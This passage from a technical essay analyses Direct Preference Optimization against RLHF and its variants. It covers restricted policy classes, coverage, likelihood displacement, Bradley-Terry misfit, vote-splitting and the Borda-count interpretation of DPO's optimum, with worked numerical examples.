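Here n(y, y') is the number of times raters compared the pair, and the KL divergence is between the true and predicted chances of each verdict. They describe this as a projection of the true reward onto the surface. When the true reward lies off the surface, no policy fits every pair, and the counts determine which pairs the learned policy fits well. Two developers with the same raters and model could therefore end up with different policies if they collected comparisons in different proportions.

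### A policy with one parameter

The paper's example has three responses, labelled here to match the earlier example as A (reward 2), B (reward 1) and C (reward 0). The reference policy is uniform and beta is 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, t, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(t), exp(−t) and 1. Raising t moves probability from B to A. At t = 0 the policy equals the reference and its average reward is 1. This class includes good policies, since at large t the model almost always answers A and the average reward approaches 2.

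But t also controls the other gaps. A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 2t and C's by t, and C's exceeds B's by t. Each pair therefore requires a different value of t.

- A should lead B by 1, which requires t = 0.5.
- A should lead C by 2, which requires t = 2.
- B should lead C by 1, which requires t = −1.

If raters compare A with B five times, A with C five times and B with C fifty times, the last pair dominates and DPO settles at t = −0.40. The model favours B, the second-best response, and its average reward falls from 1 to about 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, t is 0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17. If raters compare A five times with each of B and C, 19 comparisons of B with C are enough to push t below zero.

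The table also includes Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and AuxDPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls each gap towards a fixed target. AuxDPO is the fix for DPO proposed by Gopalan and colleagues. The RLHF row shows the exact optimum of the RLHF objective within the same one-parameter class.

| Method | Comparisons of A–B, A–C, B–C | t | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
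|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | none | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | −0.40 | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| IPO | 5, 5, 50 | −0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.969 |
| AuxDPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.30 | 1.199 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | 0.43 | 0.48, 0.21, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 10, 10, 10 | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | 10, 10, 10 | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.30 | 1.20 |
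| RLHF with an accurate reward model | any | 1.00 | 0.66, 0.09, 0.25 | 1.42 |

On the lopsided data, IPO moves the policy in the same wrong direction as DPO but loses less reward. It also gains less on the balanced data. A squared loss with a target gap of 0.5 reproduces both results, so IPO seems to do less damage only because it moves the policy less.

### Why RLHF does not lose reward here

With an accurate reward model, the best policy under the RLHF objective never has a lower average reward than the reference policy, however restricted the policy class is, as long as it includes the reference. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its objective value equals its average reward. The best policy's objective value is at least as high, and its average reward can't be lower than its objective value because the KL penalty is never negative. DPO has no such guarantee, because its loss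 measures how well the policy predicts raters' choices, not the reward of the policy's outputs.

The restriction still makes RLHF's policy worse. In the example, B ends up less likely than C although B is the better response, and the average reward is 1.42, compared with 1.58 for an unrestricted policy.

RLHF's advantage over DPO also depends on the reward model being more flexible than the policy. If the reward model could express only rewards of the form t, −t and 0, it would learn −0.40, 0.40 and 0 from the lopsided data, and RLHF would find exactly the same policy as DPO. Reward models often start as copies of the language model, so the size of this advantage is an empirical question.

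### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues modify the DPO loss by adding an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. Without restrictions, these numbers could fit the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. The method therefore allows only values that would not change RLHF's first small step away from the reference policy. In the example, that step depends only on the difference between A's reward and B's, so the method may add any amount to C's reward but must add equal amounts to A's and B's.

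This removes the conflict. At t = 0.5 the implicit rewards are 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Adding 1.5 to A and to B gives 2, 1 and 0, which are the true rewards. Every pair fits perfectly, so the comparison counts no longer matter and AuxDPO gives the same answer on both datasets.

The paper's proof that AuxDPO matches RLHF covers only large values of beta, which keep the policy close to the reference. At a beta of 10, AuxDPO's t is 0.050 and RLHF's is 0.053. At a beta of 1, the values are 0.50 and 1.00, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but half as far. At a beta of 0.1, the theorem does not guarantee a match.

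AuxDPO outperformed DPO in experiments with language models. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started at 25.4% accuracy. After training on general preference data, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the same test, the scores were 46.6%, 47.2% and 52.0%. Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often three models of up to 8 billion parameters gave the better of two responses a higher score. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one.

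They also found that AuxDPO's advantage was pronounced when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on, as one would expect if a restricted policy class causes the problem. But extra numbers for every response could help for other reasons, such as absorbing the effect of mislabelled pairs, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. AuxDPO also needs more memory. It reserved about 81 gigabytes on most of the processors in the 8-billion-parameter run, compared with 26 for DPO.

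### Responses that nobody compared

Gopalan and colleagues' example assumes that raters compared every pair, whereas earlier criticism of DPO focused on data in which some pairs are never compared. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave such an example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. As in the last section's case, raters compared only A with B, but here the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never answers C. The data contain a single label, which prefers A to B. A policy that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimal policy scales each answer's reference probability, which is zero for C. They also proved that any policy RLHF can reach from a dataset minimises the DPO loss, but that not every policy that minimises the DPO loss can be reached by RLHF.

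One weakness of this example is that a unanimous preference implies an infinite gap in reward. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removes this weakness by assuming that true rewards are bounded and that DPO's implicit reward is accurate, on average, for responses that the reference policy produces. DPO can fail even then. Suppose the reference produces only A and B, beta is 1, and the rewards are on a scale where an accurate implicit reward would make the two probabilities sum to one. If the implicit reward of each is too low by 0.1, the probabilities sum to exp(−0.1), or 0.905. The remaining 0.095 must go to responses that the reference never gives. This makes the KL penalty infinite, so the policy's RLHF objective is minus infinity.

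Their theorem shows that DPO can guarantee a good policy only with global coverage, meaning that no policy in the class makes any response more than K times as likely as the reference does. If the implicit reward is also accurate, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to K times the square root of that reward's average squared error. RLHF needs less coverage. If the reward model's outputs never exceed R in size, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, so the reference has to cover only the policies within that distance.

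For language models, this is a difference of degree. A language model gives every response some probability, so K is finite, but a long answer can easily have a probability of exp(−100), which makes DPO's bound useless. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's constant can also be exponentially large.

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO loses reward even though the reference policy is uniform over three responses, which makes K equal to 3. This is compatible with the theorem that global coverage is sufficient, because the theorem also assumes an accurate implicit reward. No policy in the example's one-parameter class has an average squared error below 0.5, even after the most favourable shift. Gopalan and colleagues object that Song and colleagues prove only that a bad policy can satisfy their accuracy assumption, not that DPO training would return it.

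Experiments suggest that trained models sometimes end up with such policies. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter code model on competition problems, with correct and incorrect programs from the dataset as winners and losers. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems before DPO and none afterwards, and it often wrote meaningless code. PPO, with the tests as the reward, raised the share solved from 15.2% to 22.4%. Rater disagreement cannot explain DPO's collapse, because tests decided which programs were correct. Drawing new pairs from the current model and labelling them with the tests helped only a little, giving 3.2%. Repeated rounds of DPO on new pairs worked much better on a safety dataset, raising the share of safe answers from 71.8% to 99.9%, although the answers remained less helpful than PPO's.

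Song and colleagues proposed HyPO, a repair that needs no extra labels. It keeps DPO's loss on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current model's own samples. On forum summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model won 50.5% of its comparisons with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and HyPO kept it closer to the reference model. They note that HyPO still performs worse than PPO. The online variants of DPO that Mistral and the Apertus developers use address the same weakness.

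### Likelihood displacement

Coverage theorems show that the loss permits bad policies, but they do not explain why gradient training would move towards one. Several groups noticed in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement and reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

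Language models score each possible next word by multiplying a vector that represents the text so far by a vector for that word. A DPO step moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors have a single dimension that measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, so the step moves the text vector towards agreement. A step of one unit raises the score of "Yes" by one and lowers the scores of "No" by one and "Never" by two. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. If the model had a separate, freely adjustable score for each word, the step would raise "No", lower "Never" and leave the other scores unchanged, so "No" could only become more likely.

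The effect is strongest when the two responses are similar. Razin and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to score this similarity and find the training pairs that cause the most displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this, and worked better than adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response.

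Displacement is sometimes useful. If every response in the data is mediocre, a good model should make all of them less likely and something better more likely. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses that shared 16 features, with comparisons covering only half of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. When the responses shared no features, DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but regardless of their quality.

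These failures need different remedies because they have different causes. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the minimiser itself is the wrong policy, so a better optimiser would only get closer to it. When comparisons miss some responses, the loss has many minimisers or near-minimisers, and the one the model approaches depends on the training path, which Razin and colleagues analyse. But the preferred response can also lose probability at the exact minimum. In the one-parameter example, A's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.21 although raters prefer it in both of its pairs. On the lopsided data, DPOP, a DPO variant that penalises any fall in the preferred response's probability, ended at the same t of −0.10 as IPO, so the penalty reduced the loss of reward but did not prevent it.

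### Is the equivalence with RLHF conditional?

Yang and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the RLHF optimum ranks every labelled pair as the raters do. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the condition is

log(π₀(w)/π₀(l)) > −(r(w) − r(l))/β

In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the left side for A and B is −2.08 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails.

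DPO's derivation does not need this condition, and Yang and colleagues accept in their appendix that the substitution works whichever response the optimum favours.

The argument that the condition is nevertheless necessary starts at the RLHF optimum, shifts a little probability from the worse response to the better one, and calculates that the DPO loss falls. But this calculation includes only the labels that favour the better response. In the example, raising A's lead over B in implicit reward from 1 to 1.2 lowers the loss on labels for A from 0.313 to 0.263. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, 27% of the labels favour B, and the loss on those rises from 1.313 to 1.463. The average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.586, so the RLHF optimum does minimise the DPO loss.

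The argument also never uses the assumption that the condition fails. If no labels favoured the worse response, the same shift would lower the loss for every reference policy, including those that satisfy the condition, and the other half of the theorem would be false. When a pair has only one label, DPO widens the gap without limit, but so does RLHF's reward model, however good the reference policy is.

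The limit in this theorem therefore applies to both DPO and RLHF. Lowering beta or improving the reference policy can help, but switching to RLHF would not. The cases where DPO does worse than RLHF come from restricted policies and missing comparisons.

The shared limit may matter often. Yang and colleagues checked the condition on preference data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1 and found that 45.5% of pairs violated it. However, their reward gaps look too small. The gaps average 0.20 after division by beta, so the average gap itself is 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that would mean raters split about 50.5 to 49.5. The scores are probably not on the scale that Bradley-Terry requires.

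Their repair, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for making each winner more likely than its loser. The resulting loss is DPO's with a margin of γ × (1/π₀(w) + 1/π₀(l)), where γ sets the strength of the added term. They prove that a large enough γ makes every winner more likely than its loser. For A and B in the example, their formula gives a threshold for γ of 0.096. But the proof again leaves out the minority labels. With 27% of labels favouring B and γ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when A is only 0.72 times as likely as B. The formula also gives extremely large margins for long responses, because the probability of any one long text is tiny, so the experiments presumably rescale the margin.

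In those experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.6% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, after CPO and 28.9% after DPO. In the most relevant test, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policies by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, was then between 15% and 17%, while CPO's was between 24% and 28%. The damage also lowered CPO's win rate, which was 34% with an undamaged reference and the same judge. The results show that a margin helps when the reference is poor, but not that DPO does worse than RLHF in that case, because the paper did not train an RLHF model from the damaged references.

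## When can one score per response describe the preferences?

DPO can misrepresent raters' preferences even when the policy can express any distribution, raters have labelled every pair an unlimited number of times, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. It gives each response one score and predicts every choice from the difference between the two responses' scores, and some patterns of preference do not fit that form.

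### The sum around a triangle

The log-odds of a preference probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of A over B equals r(A) − r(B). Going around three responses therefore gives

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

since each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2.

Wills and colleagues turn this into a measure of misfit called the triangle-curl. They square the sum of the log-odds around a triple of responses, then average over prompts and over triples drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the compared responses. They prove that the triangle-curl is zero if and only if the preferences have the Bradley-Terry form. The equation above shows that Bradley-Terry preferences give zero. Conversely, if all triangles sum to zero, each response can be scored by its log-odds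 against any fixed base response, and the log-odds between any two responses then equal the difference between their scores.

They also bound what the misfit costs. With unlimited capacity, and as long as no pair is unanimous, their result reduces to

(δ²/6) × triangle-curl ≤ lowest possible excess loss ≤ (1/24) × triangle-curl

The excess loss is measured against the best function that can assign each pair its own value. The constant in the upper bound follows because a log-odds error of e adds at most e²/8 to the logistic loss, and the closest set of score differences leaves an average squared error of one third of the triangle-curl. The lower bound holds only if all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. A network of limited size adds a term to the upper bound that shrinks as the network grows, but the triangle-curl term remains.

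### A cycle and a consistent order

This misfit matters differently in the following two cases. In the first, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each log-odds is log 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 log 2. In the second, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C, so the majority preferences form a consistent order. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two figures would imply that 69% prefer A to C, but only 60% do, so the sum is log 1.5 instead of zero. The table assumes that pairs and triples are drawn uniformly from the three responses with replacement, and draws that repeat a response contribute nothing.

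| | Cycle | Consistent order |
|---|---|---|
| True p(A over B), p(B over C), p(A over C) | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Sum of log-odds around the triangle | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Triangle-curl | 0.96 | 0.037 |
| Probabilities predicted at the DPO minimum | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.63 |
| Lower bound on excess loss | 0.018 | 0.00082 |
| Actual excess loss | 0.038 | 0.00146 |
| Upper bound on excess loss | 0.040 | 0.00152 |

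In the cycle, DPO gives the three responses equal scores and leaves the policy at the reference, although the ordering A, B, C would have agreed with 56% of the labels. In the consistent order, DPO ranks all three responses correctly and only misstates how strongly raters hold each preference. Triangle-curl therefore measures misfit in the probabilities, and a positive value does not imply a wrong ranking. Estimating triangle-curl from real preference data would require repeated labels on all three pairs of a triple, and Wills and colleagues leave this to future work.

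Switching to RLHF would not help in either case. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not Bradley-Terry holds, provided the loss has a finite minimiser. Fitting RLHF's reward model involves the same compromise among the pairs, which carries over to the policy.

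### Which data have the Bradley-Terry form

Preference datasets usually record only which response won and which lost. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) asked which ways of producing such records yield Bradley-Terry data. They define the probability that one response is preferred to another as the share of the pair's records in which it won. They proved that these probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form whenever the process draws the winner and loser independently, given the prompt. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser.

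For example, suppose the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the loser is drawn independently with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The record "A beat B" has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and "B beat A" has 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so p(A over B) is 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.83 for B over C and 0.94 for A over C. The log-odds are 1.10, 1.61 and 2.71, and the first two add up to the third. Conversely, any set of Bradley-Terry probabilities could have come from a process of this kind.

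The half of Olmo 3's pairs that had no judge seems to fit this description, since the winners came from a large model and the losers from a much smaller one. If the two models answered independently, the pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward that DPO aims for is the log ratio of the large model's probability of a response to the small model's. So the score may not measure quality even when the fit is perfect. The developers also wouldn't see the fit in their data, because nearly every long answer appears only once, as either a winner or a loser.

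The condition fails when the winner depends on the loser, as in Pukdee and colleagues' example of a preferred response made by editing the rejected one. They suggest checking for such dependence before trusting a Bradley-Terry fit, but concede that the statistical tests are hard to apply to data as complex as text.

If the data do not have the Bradley-Terry form, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities nearest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Gopalan and colleagues found the same formula for restricted policies, but the counts affect the result even here, where the policy can express anything. In the cycle, suppose that raters compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs. With a uniform reference and a beta of 1, DPO then gives A a probability of 0.43, C 0.32 and B 0.24. If they compared B with C ten times as often instead, B would have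 the highest probability, even though the raters' opinions are the same in both datasets.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation with 16 items. They trained one model on Bradley-Terry data and another on data that violated the Bradley-Terry assumptions but had the same nearest Bradley-Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, both models learned nearly the same scores. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first model and 6.6 for the second, and most of the second model's error would remain with unlimited data.

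### Labels that always agree

A unanimous preference for A over B implies an infinite gap in reward. The bounds on excess loss therefore exclude such pairs, and the DPO optimum gives B a probability of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that this happens for every value of beta, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy has no effect.

Labels are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of raters prefer A and developers collect three labels, all three favour A 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust to unanimous labels because its developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although early stopping can provide some of it.

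Their remedy, IPO, changes what the policy maximises. Under Bradley-Terry, the RLHF objective amounts to maximising the average log-odds of beating a response from the comparison data, minus the KL penalty. On that scale, raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. IPO maximises the average probability of winning instead, which can never exceed 1. The resulting loss on each label is proportional to

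(u − 1/2)²

where u is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. On a single pair with split labels, the gap settles at p − 1/2. A unanimous preference therefore produces a gap of 0.5, not infinity. With a uniform reference, A's probability becomes 0.51 at a beta of 10, 0.62 at a beta of 1 and 0.99 at a beta of 0.1, whereas DPO gives 1 in all three cases. In a simulation with three responses and one label per pair, all consistent with one order, DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every beta tested. IPO stayed near the reference when beta was large.

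IPO does not assume Bradley-Terry, but it still gives each response a single number. If raters compare all pairs equally often, that number is the response's chance of beating a randomly drawn one. In the cycle every response has a chance of 0.5, so IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, as DPO does. IPO also lacks DPO's equivalence with RLHF when Bradley-Terry does hold. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference and a beta of 1, IPO gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for RLHF. Part of this difference is scale, because beta weighs the penalty against a probability in IPO and against a reward in RLHF.

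One example offered in IPO's favour is doubtful. It has four responses, one of which beats each of the others 75% of the time. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, DPO at a beta of 0.1 picks a different response, which beats one rival 99% of the time and loses to the other two. That cannot happen at the exact minimum if raters compare all pairs equally often, because the fitted scores must then reproduce each response's average win rate, which is 0.75 for the first response and 0.50 for the second. Uneven sampling or unfinished training may explain the result.

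IPO also doesn't solve the coverage problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss limits how far the ratio between two responses' probabilities can move from the reference, but not how far each probability can move.

### Changing the link

Bradley-Terry is one of a family of models of the form p(y over y') = F(r(y) − r(y')), where the link F is an increasing function that turns a reward gap into a probability. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function, and the older Thurstone model uses the normal distribution. A different link can fit some preferences that Bradley-Terry can't. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.73, but A to C with probability only 0.80. No Bradley-Terry rewards fit these probabilities, and DPO's best fit predicts 0.69, 0.69 and 0.84. A link with F(1) = 0.73 and F(2) = 0.80 fits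 them exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C.

No choice of link function lets a model with one score per response represent cyclic preferences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that all models in this family satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two majorities. The paper also compares parameter counts. For ten responses, nine free scores must describe 45 pairwise preference probabilities.

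Preferences can follow a consistent order and still fit no link model. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, whose fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it leads by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise they choose by comfort, with some randomness. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so the score gap between cars 1 and 2 must be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. It follows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 must be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4. No link model fits these probabilities because buyers consider two qualities, although every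 buyer would agree on the order. Shah and colleagues proved that the average squared error of the best link model can stay above a fixed constant however many items there are.

They cite evidence that people's choices often fit this pattern. One analysis by Ballinger and colleagues rejected every specific link function it tested, but strong stochastic transitivity usually held. Those experiments did not involve judgments of language model responses.

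*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) generalises DPO's choice model about as far as one score allows. It starts from axioms about how people choose, lets them abstain, and proves that the probability of choosing y over y' is still a strictly increasing function of the difference between their utilities. The probabilities of the two verdicts may now sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining. Cycles are still impossible, and so is the order with probability 0.6 on every pair, because a strictly increasing function gives a higher value to a larger difference.

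Their main theorem is that, for any strictly increasing loss function and any strictly increasing link, a strictly proper loss connects them. A proper loss is one whose average is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people who design new losses need not commit to a model of human choice, and that the loss need not be convex. The theorem does not cover IPO's loss, because that loss rises again once the winner's lead passes the target.

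The theorem is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A proper loss has two parts, one for each verdict, but the paper's training objective applies the same part to every winner–loser record. Minimising this objective is guaranteed to recover the true probabilities when the two parts mirror each other, as they do in DPO, but not in general. The link function must also match how raters choose. The preferences of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.80 satisfy the paper's choice model, yet fitting them with DPO's logistic loss gives the wrong value for all three. In the paper's small experiment, on a model of 2 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of a non-convex loss with an exponential loss, not with DPO's logistic one. The non-convex versions won 54.5%, 53.0% and 44.6% of the comparisons, averaged over two runs.

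### Dropping the single score

A cycle needs a model that does not reduce each response to one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent a response by one or more pairs of numbers. With a single pair (a, b) for y and (a', b') for y', the log-odds of y over y' is

a × b' − b × a'

Swapping the responses flips the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a − a', which is Bradley-Terry. If b can vary, the model can also represent cycles. For example, if A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle at (0.89, 0), (−0.45, 0.77) and (−0.45, −0.77), the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.69, which is log 2. The model therefore reproduces the 2/3 cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that k pairs of numbers per response are enough to represent any log-odds among k responses. Their model processes each response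 only once, whereas a model that takes two responses together as input must process every pair.

On four cyclic datasets built from UltraFeedback, the new model predicted 100% of the preferences and a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. No ordering can satisfy more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so 63% is close to the maximum of 67%, although the paper likens the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. The training and test comparisons were different pairs from the same dataset, so the result does not show how well the new model handles unfamiliar data.

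The gains on ordinary data are harder to attribute to cycles. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% for one with 8 billion. Each RewardBench item tests whether the model prefers the better of two responses, and separate pairs cannot form a cycle. The gains may instead come from the extra numbers making the model easier to train, especially when it is small.

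Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with each kind of preference model and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2 in 12 settings. Training with the general model gave a higher raw win rate but longer answers in all 12. After an adjustment for length, Bradley-Terry did better in 10 of the 12.

A richer preference model also does not settle what the policy should do when preferences form a cycle. Their training method makes a response more likely if it has high average log-odds of being preferred to the current policy's outputs. In the 2/3 cycle with a uniform policy, that average is zero for A, B and C, so the policy does not change.

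### Choices among more than two responses

Even when Bradley-Terry fits every pair perfectly, it can fail once raters choose from a longer list. Its standard extension to longer lists makes the chance of choosing a response y proportional to exp(r(y)). This implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on offer. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows why language violates this. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, raters comparing the answers "dog", "cat" and "feline" in pairs will split evenly on all three pairs. The triangle-curl is then zero, and equal rewards fit the pairs exactly. With all three answers on offer, equal rewards predict a third of the choices for each, but "dog" still gets half and the two synonyms share the rest.

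The same vote-splitting can make DPO favour a minority. Suppose that 60% of raters like one kind of answer and 40% another, and the list contains two answers of the first kind and one of the second. If the majority splits evenly, its two answers each get 30% of the choices and the minority's answer gets 40%, so the minority's answer has the highest implicit reward. With a uniform reference and a beta of 0.1, DPO gives that answer a probability of 0.90. If the same raters had compared the answers in pairs, DPO would have given it less than 0.01.

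Xu, Dong and colleagues derived a threshold for when this happens. In their version of DPO, the penalty fades as the dataset grows, and the policy ends up giving only one kind of answer. If raters choose among answers sampled from a reference policy that produces the majority's kind 80% of the time, the majority needs more than 50% support to win when raters see two options, but more than 66% when they see four. A reference policy that already favours the majority makes the problem worse, because more of the options are the majority's kind and split its votes.

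They also tested a reward model on one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 acted as the raters and chose its own informative answers over GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did so in less than half.

Most DPO datasets consist of pairs, but this avoids the problem only if raters saw two responses at a time, because splitting a choice from a longer list into winner–loser pairs brings it back. In the 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 example, the minority's answer would win 57% of its pairs against each of the others, although only 40% of raters prefer it.

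## How does DPO settle disagreement between people?

Raters often disagree because they want different things, but DPO still gives each response a single score. Each label is in effect a vote for one response over another, and fitting the scores combines the votes into one ranking, as a voting rule does. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this step is usually described as statistical estimation, which hides the choice of rule. The logistic loss determines the rule, so developers do not pick it.

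Such a rule is necessary even when raters are careful. Suppose three people with consistent tastes rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is the cycle from the last section. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) also proves that a population can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when every person in it follows the model exactly.

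### The Borda theorem

DPO applies a rule close to the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns one point for every rival ranked below it. With three options, a voter's first choice earns two points, the second earns one and the last earns none. Each point represents a win over one rival on one ballot, so the points can be counted from pairwise comparisons alone. The Borda score expresses the total as the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the comparison set.

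To prove the link, fix a prompt and let d(z) be the share of response z among the responses that developers sample for comparison. They draw both members of each pair independently, and a response drawn against itself counts as half a win. Then

Borda(y) = sum over z of d(z) × p(y over z)

Suppose that raters label an unlimited number of pairs and that the fit may give each response y any score s(y).

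1. Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. In comparisons between y and z, a share p(y over z) of the labels push y up and the rest push it down. The net upward push works out as p(y over z) − σ(s(y) − s(z)), the actual win rate minus the predicted one.
2. At the minimum of the loss, the pushes on y from all its comparisons cancel. Its average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate, which is Borda(y).
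3. Let f(t) be the win rate that the fitted model predicts for a response with score t, so f(t) = sum over z of d(z) × σ(t − s(z)). Every response shares the same f, and f rises with t because σ does.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give Borda(y) = f(s(y)). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and vice versa.
5. In DPO, s(y) is the implicit reward, which rises with the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). The ratios therefore have the same order as the Borda scores.

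The proof does not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, but it requires a finite minimum, which unanimous labels can rule out, and pairs drawn independently from a single pool. The uneven cycle in the last section meets these conditions. Comparing A with B ten times as often as the other pairs is equivalent to sampling A and B ten times as often as C. The Borda scores are then 0.57 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.43 for B, the same order as DPO's probabilities. With four or more responses, developers can choose pair counts that no single pool would produce, and the theorem then does not apply.

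*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the scores must also be free to take any value. In Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example with lopsided data, A had a Borda score of 0.79 and B had 0.60, but DPO gave B the highest probability because the policy's single parameter did not allow the better fit.

The theorem is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so in 1957. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model held. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form while comparing Zermelo's method with Borda voting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then proved it for RLHF reward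 models, adding a small penalty on large scores so that a finite minimum always exists. Shirali and colleagues extended the theorem to DPO's probability ratios.

### Five voters and three colours

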